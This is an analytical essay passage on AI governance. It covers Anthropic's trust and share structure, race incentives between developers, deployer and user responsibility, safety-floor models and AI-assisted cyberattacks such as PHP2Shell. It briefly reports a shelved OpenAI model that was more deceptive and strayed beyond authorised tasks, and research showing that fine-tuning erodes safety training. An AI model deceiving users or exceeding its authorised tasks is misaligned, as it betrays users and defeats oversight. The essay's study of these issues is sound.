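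The trust also has what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. The lawyers who designed the trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the required majority rises over time, as the technology becomes more powerful. loops could find no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

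People disagree about whether the switch is a flaw. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Fried thinks the switch makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know they can lose their jobs will not push too far. Both arguments are reasonable. Stockholders are most likely to use the switch when a safety measure would cost them a lot of money, and outsiders may then have nobody else to rely on. Nobody has tested the switch so far.

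### What Anthropic's new shareholders can decide

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial offering on record. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Share in profits |
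|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One vote each, 49.9% in total at most | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

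The public bought Class A shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders could not agree, the founders' share would follow the public vote, so the public's votes would count. The founders' share also lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would serve staggered three-year terms after that lapse, which would slow a hostile takeover.

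Hart and Zingales suggested both unequal voting rights and staggered terms to founders who want their companies to stay clean. These devices protect Anthropic from amoral drift through a takeover. They also prevent public-spirited shareholders from using their votes to impose more caution than the founders want.

Anthropic's seven founders can hold back at little cost to themselves. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which would give the seven roughly a tenth. If a precaution costs Anthropic $1 billion, they bear about $100 million of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, after which they would bear about $20 million and still control 50.1% of the vote. Friedman would have objected that they are spending other people's money, although anyone who bought the shares could read the terms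 beforehand. But money may not be the founders' main temptation, since people who believe they are the most responsible developers have another reason to want to stay ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the arrangement has moved this power from investors towards the staff, whom the *Harvard Law Review* chapter described as a main source of the drift.

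The prospectus sets out a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance its stated purpose with other interests, including profit. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and the prospectus does not rank it above profit. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

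Before the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty to balance might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Any such discount was hard to see in the first day's trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, compared with the expected $1.5 trillion that KSL had reported. Investors may approve of the mission, or may expect it to cost them very little.

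Anthropic's spending commitments may limit it more than its shareholders can. Hart and Zingales observed that a founder who wanted managers to chase profit could load the company with debt. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. The comparison with debt is loose, because the company is growing fast and may be able to resell some of the capacity. But a long pause in releasing models would be much harder to afford while Anthropic has to pay for these commitments.

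### The race between developers

Competition can prevent restraint even when owners and directors want it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn $50m if both are careful. A firm that hurries spends an extra $10m, takes $35m of profit from a careful rival, and does $30m of damage to outsiders. These figures are invented and leave out the benefits to users.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
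| A is careful | A $50m, B $50m, damage 0 | A $15m, B $75m, damage $30m |
| A hurries | A $75m, B $15m, damage $30m | A $40m, B $40m, damage $60m |

A earns more by hurrying, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both hurry. If both had been careful, each would have ended up with $10m more, and society would have got $100m instead of $20m.

Firms that compete year after year can sometimes escape this trap. Imagine that each firm stays careful as long as the other does, and hurries for ever once the other has cheated. If a firm values a dollar of next year's profit at δ dollars today, it will stay careful when

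$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ \ge\ 75 + \frac{40\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{5}{7}.$$

Most established businesses value the future more than that. But the bargain fails if the firms cannot see what each other is doing, or if one of them thinks a lead now could decide the contest permanently. Anthropic appears to take the second possibility seriously. According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, the core of the company's plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not do so.

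Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not carry out the rest of a programme called "Pacing the Frontier" on its own and wants it to apply across the industry. The table shows why a firm might say this sincerely. If A alone becomes careful, its profit falls from $40m to $15m, but if both firms do, each gains $10m. However, a conditional promise does not protect outsiders until somebody brings the other firms in and checks that they comply.

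Hart and Zingales argued that competition does not always drive out good behaviour. Suppose a factory can make ten units, at $8 each with a clean process or at $5 each with a dirty one that does $40 of damage. At a price of $10, the dirty process earns $50 and the clean one $20, so being clean costs the owners $30. If competition pushes the price down to $6, the clean factory would lose money and have to close, but its owners would give up only the $10 they could have earned with the dirty process. Shareholders who would not sacrifice $30 to prevent $40 of harm might well sacrifice $10. The argument works where fierce competition has left little profit to lose. It is less reassuring for AI, where a few firms are competing for what they expect to be enormous profits. Managers and staff also have their own reasons to keep a company open.

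### "If we stop, a worse rival will do it"

Hart and Zingales discuss a company whose only competitor is dirtier and can sell the same product for less. If the company becomes clean, it loses its customers to the competitor, which may then do more damage than the company would have. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and leave the question open.

Part of the answer depends on how much damage the rival adds. In the table, suppose B is hurrying and A becomes careful, which avoids $30m of damage. Let $r$ be the extra damage B does, as it takes over A's customers, for each dollar of damage that A avoids. Society then gets $90m in profit, less B's original $30m of damage and the additional $30m × $r$. A's restraint is better for society than both firms hurrying if

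$$90 - 30 - 30r > 20, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

If $r$ is zero, society gets $60m, three times what it gets when both hurry. If $r$ is one, B replaces all the damage A avoided, and society gains only the $10m that A no longer spends on hurrying. If $r$ is 1.5, society gets $15m, less than if A had kept hurrying. So the excuse works only if the rival is considerably worse than A, not just willing to do the same thing, and if A's withdrawal is what lets the rival do the additional harm.

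For many of the harms in the record so far, $r$ is close to zero. If Anthropic had isolated its test environment, no rival would have broken into that company instead. Using clean power for a data centre may slow a developer down, but it does not make a competitor's turbines pollute more. The excuse that a rival would cause the harm anyway is stronger when a developer releases an open-weight model and a comparable one is already available. Moonshot used this argument to defend the hacking ability left in its model.

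The race to build more capable systems is the hardest case, because a firm's presence can change how fast the others go. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter dates the commercial race from OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. It also describes how OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added profit-making parts because it could not raise enough capital to compete. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic with a commitment to safety. Each of these companies may have made AI safer than it would otherwise have been, but each also put more competitive pressure on its rivals. If A's withdrawal led B to slow down, $r$ would be negative, but nobody has a good estimate of $r$. The developers' own judgments are suspect, since every firm can believe that its competitors are worse, and they cannot all be right.

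A favourable $r$ would not settle the moral question either. Someone who agrees with Mejia that owners may not authorise a wrong will not accept the excuse that a competitor was about to commit it.

### Shelved models and resignations

Developers sometimes delay or shelve models. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks its users had authorised. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

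OpenAI gave up a product launch while its closest competitors were releasing new models, which is evidence that competition doesn't make restraint impossible. But the sacrifice was limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers would have noticed the fault and firms don't want to buy an agent that deceives them. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased its customers and harmed only outsiders. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally. The break-ins earlier in the year came from tests, some of them on models not yet on sale.

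Some people close to the developers thought their restraint inadequate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading developers.

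Insiders know things that outsiders don't, and leaving a well-paid job is a more credible sign of concern than criticism from someone with nothing to lose. But two resignations are weak evidence of what thousands of other employees believe. Some may disagree with Coxon and Robinson, while others may share their fears but stay because they think they can do more good inside, or because their shares are worth too much. A resignation also doesn't show outsiders how large the risk is.

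The departures are consistent with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can reject one faulty model and still build the next too fast, and Coxon's complaint was about the enterprise as a whole. Resignations may even weaken restraint if the most cautious people leave and less cautious ones replace them. In 2023 about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees forced the board to back down by threatening to quit together. A similar threat over safety would put far more pressure on a developer than people leaving one at a time.

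## Can the firms and people who use a model make it safe?

Developers have only partly restrained themselves, so much of the work of making AI safe falls to deployers and users. They often know more than the developer about what could go wrong in their own line of work. But many of them cannot see or change the part of the system that causes the problem, and a rule that makes them responsible can give the developer a reason to do less about safety.

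### Harms that depend on the use

Many harms arise only in particular settings. A model that sometimes invents drug doses is dangerous in a hospital but not in a spelling tool. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) observes that worries about a chatbot in a medical screening tool may not apply to similar technology in a grammar checker.

The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt it to its many uses, according to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, notes that deployers may also hold data on real users that the developer never gets. For example, a hospital can see which of the model's answers its doctors had to correct.

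Such knowledge can make correction cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would have to spend $30m to make its model reliable about drug doses. Only 40 of its 1,000 deployers work in medicine, and each can block questions about doses for $100,000, so those 40 can prevent the harm for $4m. If the block also costs them $6m in lost business, the total correction cost is $10m, a third of the avoidance cost. The firms also have a commercial reason to act if the errors would hurt their own customers, who can switch to a competitor.

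### What deployers cannot see or control

The hospital can block a topic without knowing much about the model. Other faults are harder to fix from outside, because deployers often can't examine the underlying model. Williams and colleagues add that a firm with only API access may struggle to repair a fault even after finding it. A firm with an open-weight model can do more, but it has to run the model itself. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as shifting operating costs from developer to deployer.

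The problem grows when several suppliers contribute to one product. A firm can usually see little of its supply chain beyond the companies it has contracts with, a limit that Cen and colleagues call the "accountability horizon." Hiring software, for example, may combine one vendor's résumé reader with another's ranking algorithm and a third's scoring model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that the firm legally responsible for such a system is often not the one with technical control over it. An employer may be held responsible for a bias that it can measure only in the final result.

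Deployers can also disable a safeguard by accident, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two older open models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, film reviews and computer code. One explanation reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) is that safety training changes only a small part of the model's parameters, so later training easily undoes it. A company that builds a mathematics tutor would probably test whether its mathematics had improved, but might never notice that it had also become more likely to explain how to make a weapon.

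The two models are old, and *Unforgotten Safety* also tests ways to preserve the safeguards during fine-tuning. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment that found the same accidental damage in models available through an API, so the problem isn't confined to open models.

A deployer may also add abilities that the developer never tested. According to research that Williams and colleagues cite, most common improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine, raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So a firm with a small budget can turn a model that passed the developer's safety tests into one that might fail them.

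Deployers are also numerous. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. If each repeated a $5,000 safety test, together they would spend $90m. Many firms are too small to employ anyone who could run the test properly. Williams and colleagues expect that some would leave the market if the law required the test, and that others would ignore the law because they thought an inspection unlikely.

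Researchers have found that verifiable cases of a modified model causing real harm are "surprisingly scarce". Such harm may be rare, or it may be hard to trace to a modification. There is strong evidence, mostly from experiments, that deployers can weaken safeguards, but nobody knows how much damage has resulted.

### What the law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act tries to solve the information problem by having each firm pass on what the next one needs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) follows this process for hiring, which the Act classes as a high-risk use. The developer must give documentation to the company that builds the hiring software. That company gives instructions to the employer, who must keep a human in charge of the system and tell applicants what part it played. If an applicant asks for an explanation, the employer must set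 out the main elements of the decision, but its explanation is limited by what the suppliers have passed on.

The Act places few of the developer's duties on firms that modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm takes on these duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used in the original training, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Even a firm above the threshold has to document only its own changes. This protects small firms from paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether the safeguards still work.

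Williams and colleagues would use a different test, and only for models that the law already regulates. A firm would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if it had knowingly and significantly weakened the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. This test would cover a firm that removes safeguards on purpose, but could miss the mathematics tutor, whose makers don't know anything is wrong. Partly for such cases, Williams and colleagues want developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, warn deployers about dangerous ones and add safeguards where they can. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API could also monitor it and withdraw access, which it can't do with open weights. The Commission also exempts the developers of many open models from the duty to supply documentation, unless the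 model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

Some of the duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks those rules demand too much and that the postponement only delays them. The duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since August 2026, as Clancy (2026) said it would in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

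### How a safety rule can make a product less safe

It might seem natural to regulate the firm closest to the harm. Laufer and colleagues used a simple game to ask how the developer would respond. The game has one developer and one deployer, who move in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level $x$.
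4. The deployer adapts the model and brings the product to a final level $y$, which cannot be lower than $x$.
5. The product goes on sale, and the firms divide the revenue as agreed.

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. The revenue is $r$ for each unit of final safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share σ of it. Costs are quadratic, which means that they rise with the square of the safety a firm adds, so a second unit costs three times as much as the first. The payoffs are

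$$\text{developer: } \sigma r y - c_0x^2, \qquad \text{deployer: } (1-\sigma)\,r y - c_1(y-x)^2,$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ measure how expensive safety is for each firm.

Without a floor, each firm adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The developer therefore adds $\sigma r/2c_0$ and the deployer adds $(1-\sigma)r/2c_1$. If $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves it with 0.1875.

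Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, just below what the two firms already achieve together. The developer knows that the deployer must meet this requirement, so it can supply nothing. It loses 0.005 in revenue but saves the 0.0625 it was spending. The deployer has to produce all 0.49 alone, which costs 0.2401 out of revenue of 0.245. It stays in business because it still makes a profit of 0.0049.

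| Floor | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, because the floor leaves the product less safe than it was without one. Safety falls by only 2%, but much more of the burden shifts to the deployer, whose spending on safety nearly quadruples and whose profit falls by 97%. An inspector who tested the product before and after the floor was imposed would find hardly any difference, although the developer had stopped contributing to safety altogether.

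A lower floor can do more damage. The formulas imply that, with these figures, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop contributing to safety. At 0.4, safety falls by a fifth and the deployer's profit falls by almost four-fifths. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue if it contributed nothing, so the rule has no effect.

A strict minimum safety standard for the deployer alone does raise safety. If the law requires a safety level of 1, the deployer can't afford to provide all of it, so the developer has to contribute 0.29 to keep the deployer in the market. But the developer contributes only enough for the deployer to break even, and more than doubles its own profit.

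Floors on both firms work better. If the developer must supply 0.5 and the deployer must bring the product's safety to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms could not achieve this with a promise, because once the developer had supplied 0.5, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125 instead of 0.25). That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earned without an agreement. Expecting this, the developer would not supply 0.5. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

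The equal split keeps the arithmetic simple, but in Laufer and colleagues' proof the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule, and choose the one that maximizes their combined profit. This time the developer still does its share of the work, supplying 0.245, but it takes all of the profit, about 0.37. Safety again falls to 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, with quadratic costs, whenever both firms get part of the revenue, there is some safety floor on the deployer that backfires. They also computed the outcomes of 49,686 games in which the firms choose performance as well as safety. Floors backfired there too, when they fell mainly on the deployer and were just below the safety level the firms would have reached without them. In a separate example with three deployers, a floor on the deployers alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor for the developer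 prevented this without reducing performance.

The result depends on the developer supplying some safety voluntarily, which it does in the game because customers pay for safety. Customers may pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult them, but they have less reason to pay for one that refuses to help someone blackmail a stranger. If they pay nothing for that kind of protection, the developer makes no voluntary effort that a floor on deployers could reduce. Without that payment, floors on both firms would also no longer raise their profits. The payoffs also leave out effects on outsiders, so a safety level of 0.5, or even 1, may still be too low for the public.

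### Why competition and bargaining may prevent this

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells to several competing deployers and finds no backfiring. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using the model, does further safety training and competes for customers.

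Tsoy measures safety by the number of training examples behind it. More examples mean fewer accidents, but each additional one helps less than the last. An agency's own examples suit its business better than the developer's general ones do, so $n$ examples from the developer are worth only $n^{\rho}$ of the agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If each agency wants the equivalent of $t$ examples in total, it adds

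$$\max(0,\; t-n^{\rho}).$$

Suppose $t$ is 100 and ρ is one half. If the developer supplies 1,600 examples, they are worth 40 to each agency, so each adds 60 to reach 100. A floor of 90 on the agencies changes nothing, because they already exceed it. A floor of 120 makes each agency add 80, and the developer still supplies 1,600. In Tsoy's model, a floor on deployers never lowers the developer's investment and sometimes raises it.

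The results differ partly because the agencies in Tsoy's model fill the gap without a rule. If the developer did less, they would do more, because they lose a lot from accidents. In Laufer and colleagues' game, without the floor, the deployer adds the same 0.25 however little the developer has supplied. The floor guarantees the developer that somebody else will make up the shortfall, which Tsoy's developer can already count on.

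Whether the developer bears any of the deployer's extra cost also depends on when they agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on shares of revenue before the developer does its work, so the developer bears none of that cost. In Tsoy's model, the agencies negotiate afterwards over what is left once they have paid for safety, so they pay the developer less if it leaves them more to do. The floor of 0.49 in the earlier example raised the deployer's costs by about 0.178. If the developer had borne half of that through a lower fee, it would have lost 0.089, more than the 0.0575 it gained by supplying nothing.

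Tsoy's order of events seems closer to how firms buy API access, since the developer has usually finished most of its training before they sign up. But a small deployer often pays a fixed price and can't negotiate a discount when its compliance costs rise. The developer then avoids part of the cost, as in Laufer and colleagues' game. Neither result comes from observing real companies, so they are more useful for deciding what to look for than for establishing what is happening.

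Even when nothing backfires, the developer may do too little. In the same scenario with 160 agencies, each example costs $1,000 no matter who collects it, and negotiations give the developer half of whatever an agency gains from using the model.

| Developer's examples | Each agency adds | Developer spends | Agencies spend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 60 | $1.6m | $9.6m | $11.2m |
| 6,400 | 20 | $6.4m | $3.2m | $9.6m |

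Safety is the same in both rows, but the industry saves $1.6m if the developer supplies 6,400 examples. The developer stops at 1,600 because the next example would cost it $1,000 and save the agencies about $2,000 in total, and the developer would receive only half of that saving. The agencies would pay more for a better model if they could act together, but each negotiates separately. The developer's underinvestment wastes money in this example without reducing safety, but it can also reduce safety in cases where the developer would ideally do all of the safety training itself.

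A rule for the developer can correct this. Tsoy found that requiring a minimum investment from the developer never reduces the total, even though deployers cut back in response, and that a moderate minimum raises the industry's combined profit when deployers do some of the work themselves. The two models give different results for a weak rule that applies only to deployers, but both support requiring something of the developer.

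Competition can both encourage and discourage investment in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But fierce competition also reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, which seems unrealistic with 18,000 deployers.

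His model excludes catastrophic risk. It describes frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. In the main version, deployers care about safety only because accidents cost them money. An extension adds harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. Counting that harm often justifies more investment, but not always, because safer models are cheaper to use, so firms use them more, and some accidents happen however well the model is trained. A disaster that killed thousands of strangers would fit this framework badly. The deployer could never pay for most of the damage and might never see a warning, so it would have little reason to aim for a high $t$.

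### What users can see and why they may not care

As Reed and colleagues noted, users may miss faults from further back in the supply chain. A user can tell that a chatbot is slow or gets a familiar fact wrong, but she can't see what the training data contained, which tests the model failed, or whether a deployer's fine-tuning weakened its safeguards. A notice that she is talking to a machine doesn't give her this information.

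Rare failures are especially hard to notice. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 uses. Someone who has used it 1,000 times still has a 90% chance of never having seen one:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

If a system fails about once in 10,000 uses, a user who has never seen it fail would reasonably conclude from her own experience that it was safe. A deployer that handles a million uses would have about 100 failures to learn from, if it recognised them. Users can pool their experience through reviews and news reports, which helps with faults that they notice and can describe. But a user who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

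Users can still pressure companies by leaving, which works best for harms the users suffer themselves. But users may gain from harm to outsiders. For example, a recruiter might let an AI system reject applicants without checking its decisions. Checking them would cost the recruiter $2,000 a month. It would save good applicants $5,000 in lost opportunities and save the recruiter $500 by finding people worth hiring. Society would be $3,500 better off with the checks, but the recruiter would be $1,500 worse off, so a purely selfish recruiter would skip them.

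Conscience may have more effect here than it did among scattered shareholders, because the recruiter's own decision determines what happens. She would pay for the checks if she cared about a dollar lost by the applicants more than 30% as much as a dollar of her own (1,500/5,000). Many people probably care that much about someone they have treated unfairly. But she has to know about the $5,000, and she doesn't see what happens to the applicants whom the system wrongly rejected. Her competitors may also skip the checks and charge their clients less.

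Such users influence what deployers build, so competition between deployers can weaken protection for people who don't pay for the product, even as it improves protection for those who do. If one hiring product makes recruiters review every rejection and another doesn't, the second is faster and cheaper to use, so a deployer that protects applicants may lose customers. Tsoy's travel agencies, by contrast, gain an advantage from safety because accidents cost them money.

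Some users intend to cause harm, and they will look for the least careful deployer. Suppose 17 of 18 deployers each spend $1m to block requests to write fraudulent messages. If fraudsters can easily switch to the eighteenth, which doesn't block them, the $17m may mainly move the fraud to another product, even though each of the 17 filters works.

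## Can the people at risk protect themselves?

If fraudsters can always find a careless deployer or download an open-weight model, the next people who can stop them are their targets. A company can train its staff to spot fraudulent emails, a hospital can back up its records, and a firm that makes DNA can check what its customers order. None of them needs an AI developer's help or permission. Some researchers want society to rely much more on such defences, and a wave of AI-assisted attacks tested the idea in the autumn of 2026.

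### Why defend society as well as the model?

Most work on dangerous AI has tried to control which abilities models have and who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying more attention to adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an ability while taking as given that it exists and spreads. The paper compares this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway.

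Their main reason was the falling cost of training. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6m in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule for every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more and more developers, and eventually perhaps private individuals. A single developer could make the ability available to others by releasing a model without safeguards or having one stolen, whereas a spam filter works regardless of which model wrote the spam.

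Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: an AI ability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does initial damage, and further effects follow. Adaptation can interrupt the last three. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails tailored to a company's employees, hoping to steal its secrets. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that fewer emails arrive. It can train the staff and let only a few of them open sensitive files, so that a convincing email achieves less. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that what the criminal steals is less useful.

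Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a bolder version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to reorganise around a new tool. A model can't determine whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud, since that depends on who sends it and why. Mail providers and browsers have more context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there. They also regard restricting powerful models to a few organisations as brittle, because the protection fails if anyone leaks or copies one.

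Their critics mostly disagree with them about speed. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier inventions, and that its abilities might soon outgrow society's capacity to adjust. People from both camps later agreed in a joint article that the AI of the time was a normal technology, but that a system able to do nearly all human work would not be, if it arrived soon. The argument that society can defend itself is therefore most convincing for threats that resemble old ones and grow gradually.

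Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, offered a useful way to think about the timing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Some time passes between the first model with a dangerous ability and the day when almost anyone can use a comparable one. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. If it lasts $L$ months and defenders need $D$ months to prepare, they will be ready in time only if

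$$D \le L.$$

$L$ may be short. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Moonshot claimed a lag of at least three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three months may be long enough to repair a program, but it is too short to train a new generation of security staff.

Developers also have some control over $L$, because they can hold back the weights of a dangerous model or give defenders access before anyone else. So the adaptation argument doesn't release them from responsibility. Bernardi and colleagues presented adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and pointed out that societies seldom adapt without planning. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because people took more care, and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

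### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

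It is hard to say how much of this AI caused. Victims usually see only what an attacker did to their computers, and the Japanese figures count reports, which can rise because organisations become more alert. But three agencies on three continents noticed a change within the same few months, so a coincidence is unlikely.

The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This strongly supports the adaptation argument, because it suggests that society already knows how to defend itself. It also means that many victims hadn't taken the precautions, perhaps for understandable reasons.

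Suppose a small firm could buy good security for $5,000 a year, and a break-in would cost it $50,000. If the chance of a break-in is 5% a year, its expected loss is $2,500, so the firm sensibly goes without. If AI makes attacks cheaper and the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss becomes $10,000 and the firm buys the protection. It may never suffer a break-in, and no agency will count it as a victim, but it now spends $5,000 a year where it used to lose $2,500 on average. Across a million such firms, the added cost is $2.5 billion a year, even if none of them is broken into.

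### Two flaws in 70% of the web

The clearest test so far involved PHP, a free programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers noticed some worrying bugs in it in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could work out how to exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found a flaw in PHP in August 2026 while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit PHP's source code. OpenAI had paid for the audit. Some weeks later, Google's security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, using models from both Google and OpenAI. Together the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. If so,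 a criminal with the same knowledge could also have found the flaw.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in which the discoverers kept quiet about the flaws while the people who maintain PHP's code wrote the fixes and companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections. The largest web hosts received the fixes first, so that as many sites as possible would be safe before the public release on 21 October.

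*PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that details leaked before the planned disclosure. The EU's cyber agency and the NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline until the fix was ready. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services.

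Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day (reported in Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful break-in. GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers to observe attackers, had recorded about 209,000 attempts by 28 October. Two succeeded, both against machines it had deliberately left vulnerable (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026).

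### Why so few attacks succeeded

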